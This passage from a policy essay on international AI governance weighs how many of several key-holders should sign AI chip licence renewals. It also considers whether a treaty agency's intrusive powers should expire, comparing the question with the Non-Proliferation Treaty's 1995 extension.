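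An agency could license chips by requiring k of n key-holders to sign each renewal. Switching the chips off would then take n − k + 1 refusals. If three of five holders must sign, three refusals are enough. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down every data centre in the system. If only one must sign, a violator needs just one friendly key-holder to keep its chips running. A threshold between these extremes prevents a thief or a director from acting alone, but governments would still have to bargain over who holds the keys.

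They would also have to decide when the agency's powers end. The MIRI drafts have no expiry date. A sunset clause would force the agency to justify itself regularly, but a government that knew the date could prepare secretly and wait. The NPT began with a 25-year term, which gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage over those that had them. The states without weapons gave up that leverage in 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely, and many have since complained that the nuclear powers are slow to disarm. An AI treaty could make the limits on training permanent and let only the most intrusive powers, such as interviewing researchers and controlling the chip licences, lapse unless both groups of states voted every few years to renew them.
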